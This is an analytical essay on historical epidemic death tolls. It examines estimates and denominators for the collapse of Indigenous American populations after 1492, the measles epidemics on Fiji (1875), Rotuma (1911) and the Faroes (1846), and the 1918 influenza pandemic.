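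The anthropologist Henry Dobyns saw that burials outnumbered baptisms in the mission registers of Altar, in northern Mexico. In *1491*, a forum on Native American population history (Lovell, Dobyns and colleagues, 2020), he recalls that burials took up visibly more of the pages, even though each baptism entry was usually longer. Historians could count deaths and births separately if they had registers like these for the whole hemisphere, but they have none for most of it.

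The table shows how much this matters by comparing two ways the population could have fallen from 60.5 million to 6 million by 1600. Both assume a steady population before 1492, with births and deaths each equal to 3% of the population a year. The birth and death rates are invented.

| | Deaths rise, births hold steady | Deaths rise and births fall |
|---|---|---|
| Births per year | 3% | 2% |
| Deaths per year | 5.1% | 4.1% |
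| Total births, 1492–1600 | 76 million | 51 million |
| Total deaths, 1492–1600 | 131 million | 105 million |
| Population loss | 54.5 million | 54.5 million |
| Deaths above the usual 3% a year | 54.5 million | 29 million |

The population loss is the same in both columns, but the second has only about half as many extra deaths. The rest of its loss is children who were never born. The historian and physician David Jones thinks births did fall. *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones 2003) lists hunger, overwork, slavery and social breakdown among the conditions that make people more vulnerable to disease and also lower fertility, so that a population cannot replace the people it loses.

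Even the extra deaths would not all be from epidemics, because the 54.5 million also includes the effects of war, famine and forced labour. Calling the whole figure an epidemic toll therefore overstates deaths from disease, since it includes missing births and deaths from these other causes.

### A century in yearly rates

A loss of 90% sounds like a sudden catastrophe, but over a century it requires only a modest yearly decline. If a population shrinks by the same proportion r every year, then:

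**population after t years = starting population × (1 − r)ᵗ**

A fall from 60.5 million to 6 million in 108 years is a decline of 2.1% a year. Jones calculates a similar rate, 2.3%, for a loss of 90% in 100 years. He points out that a "subtle imbalance in births and deaths" could produce such a decline, but that some places clearly collapsed much faster.

The yearly loss was far smaller as a share of the world population. A loss of 54.5 million over 108 years averages about 505,000 people a year, or 0.09% of 560 million. Fabiano estimates that the Black Death killed about 10% of humanity, a nearly identical share, but over seven years, which is 1.4% a year and about sixteen times as fast. If Europe lost half its people in those seven years, its population fell by 9.4% a year, compared with 2.1% in the Americas.

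The yearly loss of 2.1% in the Americas and the world rate of 0.09% do not fit the rule that world share equals exposed death rate times reach. The Americas held 10.8% of the world's 560 million people, and 2.1% × 10.8% is 0.23%, more than twice the world rate. They don't match because the 2.1% applies to a shrinking population, so it represents 1.3 million people in the first year but only 130,000 in the last. The rule works if the yearly loss is a percentage of the original population. A 90% loss spread over 108 years is 0.83% a year, and 0.83% × 10.8% is 0.09%.

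The rate also depends on the starting date. If the decline began in earnest with the smallpox epidemic of 1520 in Mexico, the same loss took 80 years and the rate rises to 2.8% a year. Popular Archaeology's *The aftermath of 1492* reports that some scholars think disease struck soon after first contact and others think the decline was gradual, while a Harvard study led by Matt Liebmann suggests both are wrong. An annual rate averaged over the century cannot help settle the timing.

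*The World* calls the collapse the largest human mortality event in proportion to the global population. The ranking depends on treating a century of separate epidemics, wars and famines as one event. Forecasters who apply the 10% threshold to a five-year window would not count the collapse.

### Low counts and high counts

Before 1950, most specialists thought that between 8 and 15 million people had lived in the Americas in 1492. In the 1930s, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated 8.4 million by compiling figures for each people at the time it first met Europeans. Dobyns, along with Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook, objected that diseases often travelled ahead of the colonists, so many of those populations had already shrunk by then. In 1966 Dobyns proposed 90–112 million.

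Dobyns relied heavily on depopulation ratios. If a people lost 95% of its members, the survivors are a twentieth of the original number, so multiplying the lowest later count by 20 gives the starting population. If the loss was only 80%, the correct multiplier is 5. Because this method assumes the percentage lost, dividing the loss by the starting population gives back the assumed percentage and adds no new information about how many people died.

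The historian David Henige became the best-known critic of the high counts. In *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998), he argues that the data behind them are thin and often wrong, that nobody can produce a meaningful figure for 1492, and that extrapolation is subjective even when the arithmetic hides this. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025), written by an ancient historian, summarises some of the reasons. Early travellers sometimes took their numbers from other people's stories, and by the time settlers made a proper count, disease, forced labour, expulsion and murder had already killed or driven out many of the inhabitants.

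In the forum published by Lovell and colleagues, the geographer William Denevan replies that the case for high numbers rests on more than the chroniclers' accounts. Raised fields, terraces and canals survive across much of the Americas, and Denevan takes them as evidence of food production for at least 50 million people. He also notes that Henige considered a total of 40 million "not unreasonable", which is much closer to Denevan's estimate than to Kroeber's. Denevan and Henige disagree mainly over how much confidence any figure deserves, though Denevan concedes that the data will never settle the question.

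Physical remains avoid the problem of copied numbers, but estimating population from them also requires assumptions. Dobyns argues that the great earthworks of the Bolivian Amazon required a large and well-organised workforce. Koch and colleagues mention that a few people could instead have built some Amazonian structures slowly over several thousand years. Dobyns also counted 320 occupied pueblos, the towns of the Pueblo peoples of Arizona and New Mexico, just before 1520, and only 32 that survived into the 19th century. Archaeologists had excavated too few of them for him to estimate how many people lived in each, so the 90% decline, which took three centuries, is in settlements rather than people.

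Pooling the estimates, as Koch and colleagues did, does not resolve the dispute. Book and Sword points out that later counts of Indigenous people set a rough minimum for the population of 1492, but nothing sets a maximum. A few scholars with bold methods can therefore raise an average further than cautious scholars can lower it. A median is less sensitive to extreme values than a mean, but not if the high estimates are also more numerous. In Amazonia, where one theory proposes large farming societies and the other scattered hunters and fishers, a number halfway between the two may be less likely than either.

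Genetic evidence could in principle provide an estimate that doesn't depend on written sources. Book and Sword mentions a 2011 study of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. The study found that the population fell by only about 50% some 500 years ago. This result is hard to reconcile with regional evidence of much larger losses. Some populations also left no descendants for geneticists to sample.

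### What a larger starting population changes

The table shows the same calculation for each of the main estimates. The calculation uses fixed figures of 6 million survivors in 1600 and 500 million people outside the Americas, so a higher estimate for the Americas also raises the world population.

| Population of the Americas in 1492 | Loss by 1600 | Regional share | World share |
|---|---|---|---|
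| 8.4 million (Kroeber) | 2.4 million | 29% | 0.5% |
| 40 million (acceptable to Henige) | 34 million | 85% | 6.3% |
| 54 million (Denevan) | 48 million | 89% | 8.7% |
| 60.5 million (Koch and colleagues) | 54.5 million | 90% | 9.7% |
| 112 million (Dobyns) | 106 million | 95% | 17.3% |

Every extra person in the starting population adds one to the toll, because the number of survivors stays at 6 million. The regional share also rises with the starting population, but it levels off because it cannot exceed 100%. As the starting population increases from 40 to 112 million, the regional share rises by only ten points, while the toll triples and the world share nearly triples.

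We can therefore describe what happened to the societies of the Americas despite great uncertainty about their population in 1492, provided that the lowest counts are wrong, but estimating the share of the world's population that died requires a more precise figure. Under these assumptions, that share reaches 10% only if the Americas had at least 62 million people, which is almost exactly Koch and colleagues' central estimate.

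Hispaniola's estimated percentage population loss depends heavily on its starting population, which is uncertain. The 1508 census counted 60,000 Indigenous people. Koch and colleagues describe this as an 85% fall from the 4 million reported by Las Casas, but that fall would be 98.5%. An 85% fall fits a starting population of 400,000. If the island began with only 100,000 people, as some scholars think, the loss by 1508 was 40%.

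### New diseases and conquest

In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby gave the name "virgin soil" to epidemics among people with no previous contact with a disease. According to the simplest version of the virgin soil theory, Indigenous Americans died in such numbers because they had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa.

Koch and colleagues show how disease alone could in theory account for the whole collapse. They count at least eight major new diseases and suppose that each killed 30% of the people still alive when it arrived. After eight epidemics, 0.7⁸ of the population, or about 6%, would remain. This assumes that every disease reaches everybody and that the population does not recover between epidemics. If each disease reached only half of the people, it would kill 15% of the total, and 27% would survive all eight.

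Jones accepts that most of the new diseases came from overseas and that epidemics had the dominant role, but he disputes that a lack of immunity explains why they were so deadly. "No immunity" can mean that people lacked protective genes, that they had not caught the disease in childhood, or that hunger and exhaustion had weakened their defences. Only the first is a biological difference between peoples, and the third resulted largely from how colonists treated Indigenous people.

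The evidence for protective genes is weak. The immunologist Francis Black found that the Yanomami and other isolated peoples of the Amazon responded normally to measles and to several vaccines. Smallpox and measles had probably not been in Europe long enough for natural selection to make Europeans much more resistant.

Lack of childhood exposure better explains the deaths from some diseases. In 1707 smallpox reached Iceland after a long absence and, by Jones's figures, killed 18,000 of about 50,000 people, or 36%. Koch and colleagues put the share at 20–25%. Icelanders were Europeans, so their ancestry did not protect them. Where everyone fell ill together, few people were well enough to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest, which would have raised the case fatality rate further. Measles later had similar effects on Pacific islands. But past infection gives lasting protection against only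 a few diseases, and many of the deaths may have come from pneumonia and diarrhoea, which people can get repeatedly.

Jones's strongest evidence for the effects of conquest is the variation between neighbouring places. The Maya of Lamanai, whom the Spanish colonised heavily, had higher mortality than the more isolated Maya of Tipu. The Huamanga region of Peru lost only 20% of its people between 1532 and 1570, while much of the country suffered severely. If a lack of immunity had determined the death toll, these populations should have had similar losses.

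But isolation complicates the comparison, because towns that had little contact with Spaniards were also exposed to fewer of their diseases. The historian whom Jones cites on Huamanga credits its remote, high-altitude settlements as well as shrewd politics and a high birth rate. The contrast could therefore reflect fewer infections, better health among the infected, or both. Epidemics also killed people in places that colonists had hardly touched, where war and forced labour cannot explain the deaths.

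Dividing the deaths into percentages for disease and conquest would not work well even with perfect records. If colonists destroyed a family's crops and measles then killed a malnourished child, the child might have survived either misfortune alone. Adding the deaths that would not have happened without disease to those that would not have happened without conquest would count such cases twice and give more than 100% of the total.

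### Who was exposed

Who counts as exposed also depends on the cause of the collapse. If the cause is a new disease, the exposed population is everyone the disease could reach through trade, travel and war, including people who had never seen a European. If the cause is colonisation, it includes only the people whom colonists could attack, rule, force to work or evict, a group that was small in 1492 and grew as the frontier moved.

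The people of the Inca Empire were exposed to smallpox before they were exposed to Spanish rule. The disease arrived in the late 1520s, before the Spanish conqueror Francisco Pizarro, and reportedly killed 30–50% of the people in the empire's territory. Those deaths therefore belong in a death rate for smallpox but not in one for colonisation.

North America raises the opposite problem, because Jones places most of the deaths there between the 17th and 19th centuries. Dividing the losses up to 1600 by the population of the whole hemisphere therefore includes many people whom the new diseases had not yet reached. That would normally make the exposed death rate too low, but here it casts doubt on the estimate itself, because a loss of 54.5 million means that the affected regions held at least 54.5 million of the hemisphere's 60.5 million inhabitants.

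In the regional figures that Koch and colleagues review, the lowest populations for central Mexico, Central America and the Inca heartland, which date from 1620 to 1650, add up to 2.7 million. This leaves only 3.3 million of the 6 million survivors for everywhere else, including Amazonia and North America. Recent estimates for North America alone before contact are 2.8–5.7 million, so 6 million survivors may be too few if many North Americans had yet to face their first epidemic in 1600. With 9 million survivors, the loss would be 51.5 million, or 85%.

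### Smallpox in Mexico, 1520

A single epidemic avoids most of these difficulties because it is short, has one main cause and leaves little time for births to change the population. Hernán Cortés's expedition brought smallpox to Mexico, and Koch and colleagues cite estimates that the 1520 outbreak killed 30–50% of the Indigenous population. The table applies this range to a population of 20 million in central Mexico, the most populous part of the country, which gives 6–10 million deaths.

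| Population | People | Share with 6 million deaths | Share with 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | 20 million | 30% | 50% |
| The Americas | 60.5 million | 10% | 17% |
| The world | 560 million | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The figure for the Americas is the 1492 population, but using it for 1520 makes little difference because the worst losses before 1520 were in the Caribbean, where most estimates put the original population at only 300,000–500,000.

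If Mexico had only 5 million people, as the historian Ángel Rosenblat believed, smallpox at the same death rate would have killed 1.5–2.5 million of them. The world share would fall to 0.3–0.5%, but the regional share would still be 30–50%, because the toll is calculated from the death rate. For the whole century, a lower starting population also reduced the regional share, because the toll was calculated by subtracting a fixed number of survivors from the starting population.

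The exposed population extended beyond central Mexico, since smallpox reached the Inca Empire within a decade. But coastal Peru appears to have lost only about 10% of its people at first, so applying the Mexican death rate to the whole hemisphere would exaggerate the death toll.

A second epidemic, which Nahuatl speakers called *cocoliztli*, is said to have killed 80% of the population of Mexico in 1545–1548. If central Mexico had 20 million people before 1520 and 10–14 million after the smallpox, an 80% loss would leave 2–2.8 million. That matches a later estimate of 2.7 million for 1568, but only if births made up for all the other deaths over those decades. With 5 million people at the start, the two epidemics would have left 700,000 at most, far below the 1568 figure, so anyone who accepts the low starting count has to reject at least one of the other numbers.

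The agreement supports the high count less than it seems to, because the death rate and the large starting population come partly from the same researcher and the same kinds of records. The 80% death rate comes from a 1948 study by Sherburne Cook and Lesley Simpson, and Cook later worked with Borah on an estimate of 25.3 million for central Mexico in 1519.

If estimates are taken at face value, the epidemic of 1545–1548 killed 8–11 million people in central Mexico, or 1.4–2% of humanity, in about four years. Killing 10% of the world's 560 million people in that time would have meant 56 million deaths, equal to 93% of the population of the Americas in 1492.

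## Measles on Fiji and Rotuma

Measles reached some Pacific islands centuries after it reached the Americas, by which time officials on the islands were recording population and deaths. The virus spreads very easily and people who recover are immune for life, so it soon runs out of people to infect unless the population is at least about 300,000–500,000. Before vaccination, most people in large, connected countries therefore caught it as children. On a remote island, it could be absent for generations and then infect adults and children at the same time.

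### Fiji, 1875

Fiji's leading chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in October 1874. Two months later the most senior of them, Ratu Seru Cakobau, visited Sydney, where he and two of his sons caught measles. *Epidemics in Fiji's history* (Halter, Nicole and Subramani, 2023) describes their return on the warship HMS Dido in January 1875. Fiji had no quarantine system, so the passengers went ashore, and people from several districts came to pay their respects. Ten days after the ship arrived, a government delegation that included infected people met nearly 70 chiefs from the interior of the main island to explain British rule. The chiefs shared a banquet with the delegation, exchanged gifts and took the virus home. By the time the government issued quarantine regulations on 25 February, measles had spread across the archipelago.

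The official estimate was 40,000 deaths, or a quarter of the population, but the demographer Norma McArthur thought the toll was between 30,000 and 40,000. Early reports were less reliable. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, includes a June 1875 telegram with a figure of 50,000 deaths. In August, the Evening Star's *Measles in Fiji* carried a report that gave 40,000 deaths as a third of all Fijians, which implies a population of 120,000 instead of the 160,000 implied by the official estimate. Cho (2024), in *'Microcosm of the Pacific'*, gives a population of 200,000 for 1870, which would make 40,000 deaths a fifth of the population.

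The 1881 census helps narrow this down. Fiji Bureau of Statistics' *Key Statistics* (2012) lists 114,748 indigenous Fijians in that year. If births had balanced other deaths since the epidemic, adding back 30,000–40,000 dead gives a pre-epidemic population of 145,000–155,000 and a death fraction of 21–26%. In a world of about 1.3 billion people, even 40,000 deaths were only 0.003% of the population.

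Death rates also differed greatly between groups of Fijians. According to Shanks, in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases*, about 6% of the 140 police who accompanied Cakobau died, but all or nearly all of the 69 chiefs at the January meeting may have died. The records of the chiefs' deaths are uncertain. Shanks suggests that followers crowded into the sickrooms of important men, exposing these men to more bacteria after measles had weakened them.

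### Rotuma, 1911

Rotuma is a small Polynesian island 646 km north of Suva, the Fijian capital. Britain governed it as part of the Fiji colony and, after Fiji's measles epidemic of 1875, imposed a strict quarantine and stationed a medical officer on the island to check arrivals. On 29 January 1911, while the officer was on leave, a steamer landed two women with measles. *Extreme Mortality After First Introduction of Measles Virus to the Polynesian Island* (Shanks, Lee and colleagues, 2011) uses the first death in each of the seven districts to estimate that the virus crossed the island in about five weeks. Deaths peaked in April.

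Published death rates for this epidemic differ mainly because they use different populations. *A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913), a report of a medical meeting in London, gives 489 deaths, 326 of them from measles, and 1,973 inhabitants. Dividing 326 by 1,973 gives 16.5%, but the 1,973 people were almost certainly the survivors. *Population and Health*, a chapter from a history of Rotuma, says the population fell to 1,937 after the epidemic. The last two digits are swapped, so one figure may be a misprint. Adding the 489 dead to 1,973 gives 2,462, two more than the earlier population of 2,460 in the Hawera & Normanby Star's *Island News* (1911).

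*Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* (Cant, Shanks and colleagues, 2024) uses a population of 2,401, made up of 2,399 residents and the two women who brought the virus. It also quotes a death rate of nearly 13%, but that figure comes from the 2011 study, which used a different denominator. The 2011 study divided 334 measles deaths by all 2,616 Rotumans alive in 1911, including 217 who were in Fiji or abroad and so were not exposed to the epidemic on Rotuma. Only two of those 217 died of measles. Excluding them leaves 332 deaths among 2,399 residents, an exposed death rate of 13.8%.

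| Deaths in 1911 | Population | Death fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 326 from measles (1913 report) | 1,973, probably survivors | 16.5% |
| 334 from measles | 2,616 Rotumans anywhere | 12.8% |
| 332 from measles on Rotuma | 2,399 residents | 13.8% |
| 487 from all causes on Rotuma | 2,399 residents | 20.3% |
| 332 from measles on Rotuma | 139,541 people in the Fiji colony | 0.24% |
| 332 from measles on Rotuma | about 1.7 billion people in the world | 0.00002% |

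The world share amounts to one person in about five million, because the island's residents were only 0.00014% of humanity.

The cause of death on each certificate is also uncertain. Rotuma's usual death rate in 1905–1909 was about 46 per 1,000 a year, which would mean about 110 deaths a year among 2,399 people. In 1911 there were about 376 deaths above that number, equal to 15.7% of residents. This excess is 44 more than the island's recorded measles deaths. Some of the 44 may have died of tuberculosis or dysentery that measles had made worse, and others of the influenza and mumps that followed. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* puts the share who died during the epidemic at about 16%, close to the 15.7% estimated here.

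A few old people may already have been immune. According to the 1913 report, a late chief remembered measles sweeping the island when he was a boy, and only 9 of the 176 Rotumans over 55 died of it in 1911. But people as old as 80 also died, which Shanks and colleagues take as evidence that the virus was new to every generation. Leaving everyone over 55 out of both the deaths and the population would only raise the death rate from 12.8% to 13.3%.

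### Three models of the same deaths

Three quarters of the people who died of measles on Rotuma also had diarrhoea, dysentery or another bowel illness. These deaths peaked later than deaths from measles alone. Measles suppresses the immune system, so Cant and colleagues asked whether second infections could explain the later wave. They built three models that follow people through the stages of infection and fitted them to the daily death records.

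Model 1 contains only measles. An infected person becomes infectious after an average of eight days, stays infectious for seven, and then dies or becomes permanently immune. Every death is due to the acute infection.

In the other two models, acute measles temporarily weakens survivors' immunity, and a second microbe can kill them during this period. In model 2, the microbe is new to Rotuma and arrives with measles, and people who recover from the second infection become immune to it. In model 3, it is already widespread on the island, most likely as a normally harmless gut microbe, and people can catch it repeatedly.

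The estimated case fatality rate of acute measles is 13.9% in model 1 but 2.8% in models 2 and 3, which attribute most of the same deaths to the second infection. A rough calculation gives a similar drop. If 95% of the 2,401 people caught measles, there were about 2,280 cases. All 332 deaths would be 14.6% of those cases, but the quarter without bowel illness, about 83 deaths, would be 3.6%. The published estimates are lower than these partly because Cant and colleagues left out deaths that also involved tuberculosis.

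The lower rate is similar to modern case fatality rates, which averaged 2.4% in the community in a review of measles in low-income countries. All three models reproduced the total number of deaths per day about equally well, so Cant and colleagues prefer models 2 and 3 mainly because of this similarity. Their estimates of how the virus spread also look slightly more realistic. In a population with no immunity, each case infects 3.3 other people in model 1 and 3.9 in model 2. Researchers often assume at least 12, but a study in rural Senegal found 4.6.

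The fall from 14% to 3% is weaker evidence for immune suppression than it may appear. Models 2 and 3 assume that second infections caused the bowel deaths, so the low rate for acute measles largely follows from how the models classify deaths. Those second infections must also be very dangerous, with a case fatality rate of about 60% in model 2 and 14% in model 3. Model 2 requires a second new microbe that no record mentions. Model 3 does not, but nobody has identified its gut microbe either.

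### Why so many people died

Lack of immunity explains why so many Rotumans caught measles at once, but not why so many died. Children elsewhere also had no immunity when they first caught measles, and most survived.

One possible explanation is genetic. Rotumans descended from a small founding population, so their immune-system genes may have varied little. Shanks and colleagues found that ethnic Rotumans died of measles at about three times the rate of people of mixed Pacific Islander descent. But the mixed group had only 89 members, four of whom died, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

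Evidence from other populations suggests that genes were not the main cause. In 1915 measles infected 527 Scottish army recruits. Men from Glasgow and other cities escaped, probably because they had already had it, but 12% of those from the rural Highlands died. Death rates on Pacific islands also fell within a few generations, which is very fast for natural selection. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, simulated three new diseases reaching an island of 1,000 people and returning 15 years later. The model could produce a huge first loss and a small second one without any genetic change, and it did so under a wider range of conditions if each disease became less deadly as more people became immune. This result does not rule out some genetic effect.

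The isolated islanders' limited earlier exposure to other infections may have mattered more. People in connected populations catch many respiratory diseases, which may give them some protection against severe measles. The islanders' immune systems may also have reacted harmfully to a new microbe. This could help explain the deaths of healthy adults. Measles killed 15% of Rotumans aged 16–35, compared with 10% of those aged 6–15. Nobody took blood or tissue samples that could test this explanation.

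There is better evidence that measles suppresses the immune system. More people on Rotuma died of tuberculosis in 1911 than in any other year up to 1960, as one would expect if measles had reactivated old infections. But measles suppresses immunity everywhere, so this alone cannot explain why Rotuma did worse than other places. Something else, such as the island's microbes or a lack of care, must have made the weeks after infection unusually dangerous.

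Care probably collapsed, as it did in other epidemics where most adults fell ill at the same time. Diarrhoea kills largely through dehydration, so patients who had nobody to bring them food and water were especially at risk. Babies depended most on others, and more than half of the children born in 1910 or 1911 died within two years of the epidemic. In Fiji in 1875, some villages also had hardly anyone able to find food, nurse the sick or dig graves. Halter and colleagues describe a group of villages on the island of Vanua Levu that worked with a settler family, turned a large building into a hospital and had no measles deaths. But communities that organised care in this way often stopped travelling as well, so they may have had fewer infections.

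When measles returned to Rotuma in 1927–28, nine children under 16 died, compared with about 140 in 1911. Most adults were immune by then and could look after sick children. The islanders had also had more contact with other diseases, so the comparison does not show how much of the fall in deaths was due to better nursing and how much to broader immunity.

Colonial doctors put much of the blame on the patients. The 1913 report says that feverish people made themselves worse by standing in cold streams, and the island's doctor, Hugh Macdonald, blamed parents for giving sick children fruit. Neither habit explains why measles killed 7.4% of the people in one district and 21.6% in another. Shanks and colleagues found no social or economic reason for that difference.

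### The Faroe Islands, 1846

Measles also spread widely in the remote Faroe Islands but killed few people. *Epidemiological characteristics and public health responses against measles in the Ottoman empire* (Erkmen, Tüzün and Erkmen, 2026) reports that more than 75% of the 7,782 inhabitants caught it in 1846. Shanks and colleagues put mortality there at about a tenth of Rotuma's, which would be roughly 1.4% of the population, or 110 deaths.

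The attack rate accounts for little of the tenfold gap in death rates between the Faroes and Rotuma. If 75% of people caught measles in the Faroes and 95% on Rotuma, that alone would make Rotuma's death rate only 1.3 times as high. The remaining factor of about eight comes from the case fatality rate, which was about 1.8% in the Faroes and 14.6% on Rotuma.

The Faroes had an enormous measles epidemic without an extreme death toll, even though their population was isolated. A very large share of the islanders fell ill in that epidemic, which suggests that a collapse in nursing doesn't fully explain the deaths on Rotuma. Genes could explain why Rotuma fared worse, but measles also killed only 1.8% of the isolated Inuit population of southern Greenland in 1951, and the Inuit were not closely related to the Faroe Islanders. The comparison is imperfect because doctors had antibiotics by then.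 Isolation probably made high mortality possible on Rotuma, while the microbes already present, the care available and perhaps genes affected how many people died.

### Using an island's death rate elsewhere

Applying Rotuma's exposed death rate of 13.8% to the 1.7 billion people alive in 1911 would give about 235 million deaths. Measles could not have killed nearly that many, because most adults in connected countries were already immune. In a town where 85% of people had had measles, an epidemic could infect at most 15%. Even with Rotuma's case fatality rate of 14.6%, it would kill no more than 2.2% of the town. Healthy adults could also nurse the sick. If this and broader immunity lowered the case fatality rate to 3%, the epidemic would kill at most 0.45% of the town.

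A forecaster cannot assume that the death rate would stay the same if a disease could reach more people. Rotuma's isolation meant that an outbreak there could reach very few people, but it also left nearly all of them susceptible at once, with little experience of other infections. Connecting the island to the rest of the world would let a disease spread from there to more people, but would gradually remove some of the conditions that had made measles so deadly.

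A completely new disease could recreate some of those conditions worldwide, because nobody would be immune and many carers could fall ill at once. But people in connected populations would have had more exposure to other infections than Rotumans had in 1911, so Rotuma's death rate would be a poor forecast without evidence about the new disease itself.

Isolation can also prevent an epidemic altogether. Rotuma stopped all shipping from November 1918 to February 1919 and escaped the influenza pandemic that killed about 5% of Fiji's people and a fifth of Samoa's. But influenza killed 43 people on Rotuma in 1928. Penman and colleagues note that other islands that the pandemic missed had deadly influenza epidemics decades later, even when the same viruses were not especially lethal elsewhere.

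## The 1918 influenza pandemic

The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 could reach almost everyone in the world, whereas the measles outbreak on Rotuma could reach only a few thousand people. A fairly mild wave spread in the spring of 1918, a much deadlier one followed between August and December, and many countries had a third in early 1919. The second wave reached every major inhabited region, according to *The evolution of pandemic influenza*, a study of the pandemic in India.

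The 1918 virus reached so much of the world that deaths as a share of the world population and as a share of the exposed population are almost the same. About 1.9 billion people were alive in 1918. If 10 million of them lived in places the virus could not reach, the other 99.5% were exposed, and a toll of 50 million would be 2.63% of the world population and 2.65% of the exposed population. For Rotuma, the two shares differed by a factor of about 700,000.

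The number of people who caught the virus is much less clear. Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, writes that a third of humanity fell ill and that nearly everyone alive was infected. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* puts infections at over half of the world population, while *The 1918–20 Influenza Pandemic* (Athukorala and Athukorala, 2022) puts them at over a quarter. With 50 million deaths, the case fatality rate would be 2.6% if everyone caught the virus and 10.5% if a quarter did. The exposed death rate is the same in both cases, so its main uncertainty comes from the death toll.

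### From 17 million to 100 million deaths

In 1927, Edwin Jordan estimated that the pandemic had killed about 21.6 million people. David Patterson and Gerald Pyle raised the estimate to about 30 million in 1991. *Updating the Accounts* (Johnson and Mueller, 2002) raised it to about 50 million and suggested that the true toll could be twice as high. *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget, 2018) lowered it to 17.4 million. The table divides each estimate by 1.9 billion people.

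| Estimate | Deaths | World share |
|---|---|---|
| Spreeuwenberg and colleagues | 17.4 million | 0.9% |
| Jordan | 21.6 million | 1.1% |
| Patterson and Pyle | 30 million | 1.6% |
| Johnson and Mueller | 50 million | 2.6% |
| Johnson and Mueller, upper limit | 100 million | 5.3% |

Johnson and Mueller collected death tolls country by country from other researchers. Many of these tolls covered only the autumn wave, only part of a country, or only deaths that doctors attributed to influenza. Colonial officials often overlooked rural and indigenous people. Almost every re-examination of a country's toll had raised it, so Johnson and Mueller expected the remaining figures to be too low.

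Their totals for Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe add up to 32–42 million, and Oceania had too few inhabitants to account for the 8 million more deaths needed to reach 50 million. The 50 million therefore seems to include an allowance for unrecorded deaths already, and the upper limit of 100 million is twice that. Fabiano points out that the article does not justify the 100 million figure.

Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated a death rate for a sample of countries and applied it to the whole world. They used 13 countries with good death registers, mostly in western Europe, and added British India. For each age group, they compared deaths in 1918 and 1919 with deaths in the years before and after, then corrected for war and long-term mortality trends. They found 788 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 1918 and 128 in 1919, a total of 0.92% of the population, or 0.59% without India.

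This method gives every country equal weight, so India makes up 7% of the sample (one country out of 14), although about 16% of the world's people lived there. Recent estimates put India's deaths at around 12 million, which would leave 5.4 million of the 17.4 million deaths for everywhere else. That is 0.34% of the people outside India, well below the 0.59% that Spreeuwenberg and colleagues found in their other 13 countries. Applying 0.59% to the population outside India and adding 12 million Indian deaths gives a world toll of about 21 million.

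The 13 countries also had only 159 million inhabitants. Another 1.4 billion people lived outside these countries and India, and each extra percentage point of mortality among those people adds 14 million deaths. If 2% of them died, roughly the rate in Johnson and Mueller's figures for Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa, the world toll would be about 42 million. China matters most because it had 472 million people. Johnson and Mueller put its toll at 4–9.5 million, but some researchers think the pandemic largely spared the country.

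Spreeuwenberg and colleagues consider any toll above 25 million unrealistic, mainly because of the ages of the dead. Influenza usually kills babies and old people. In 1918 it killed an unusually large number of young adults, but in India mortality rose most among children under 15. A much higher world toll would require many other countries to have had both India's high death rate and its unusual age pattern. Fabiano finds this argument convincing and adds that censuses around the world would have had to miss the resulting fall in population.

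The argument depends on India being exceptional. The sample contains no other poor country in Asia and none in Africa, so it can't show whether India's age pattern was rare or common in such places.

### India and Japan

India accounts for much of the disagreement. The earliest estimate of its toll, 7 million, included only deaths that officials had recorded as influenza. Johnson and Mueller used 18.5 million, more than a third of their world total. Ó Gráda's *H1N1 and WW1* (2024) reviews the evidence and reports a recent estimate of 20 million but also several of about 12 million. *Death and the Modern Empire* (2019) cites recent studies that support 11–14 million. Replacing Johnson and Mueller's 18.5 million with 12 million would lower the share of the world's population that died by about a third of a percentage point.

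Spreeuwenberg and colleagues suspect that even the lower figures include deaths from other causes. Influenza peaked in India between September and November 1918, but mortality was already above normal in the first eight months of the year, by an average of 77 deaths per 100,000 people a month. At that rate, a population of 243 million would have 2.2 million extra deaths in a year. Officials also recorded most of the extra deaths under "fevers", a category that included malaria.

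Subtracting all such deaths could understate the toll. Ó Gráda notes that influenza may have weakened people who then died of something else, and that those deaths arguably belong in the count. The same problem arose with the bowel illnesses that followed measles on Rotuma.

The choice of records matters even more for Japan. Estimates from death registers range from 257,000 to 481,000, or 0.47–0.88% of the population. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) instead used population counts for each prefecture and found a population loss of about 2 million, or 3.6–3.7%. But population loss includes births that did not happen, and *Birth Patterns in the Aftermath of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in India* mentions a large drop in Japanese births nine to ten months after the pandemic's peak. The higher figure therefore overstates deaths, although the registers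 may have missed many.

Chandra and Christensen (2019) responded to the low estimate in a letter to the journal, and Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2019) replied with further arguments based on the ages of the dead and on how much mortality varied between countries in other influenza pandemics. Many writers still use 50 million. A toll between about 20 and 50 million, or 1–2.6% of humanity, fits the evidence better than either extreme, because 17.4 million is hard to reconcile with most estimates for India and no calculation supports 100 million. Every figure in the table is below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

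### Unequal death rates

The world average conceals very large differences. Within India, excess mortality ranged from 0.47% in Bengal to 6.66% in the worst-hit part of the west. For the communities of Bombay, Ó Gráda gives death rates ranging from 8.3 per 1,000 among Europeans to 61.6 among low-caste Hindus. These communities shared a city and faced the same virus, so the sevenfold difference is in the death rate among people exposed, not in the share of people exposed. The communities with the highest mortality in ordinary times also had the highest death rates in the pandemic.

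Earlier infection may have protected some people. In South Africa, the mild first wave reached Durban and spread through Natal and parts of the interior. When the deadlier wave arrived a few weeks later, it killed 1–2% of the population in areas the first wave had reached and 6–9% in areas it had missed. Applying the death rate from either group of areas to the other would therefore be misleading.

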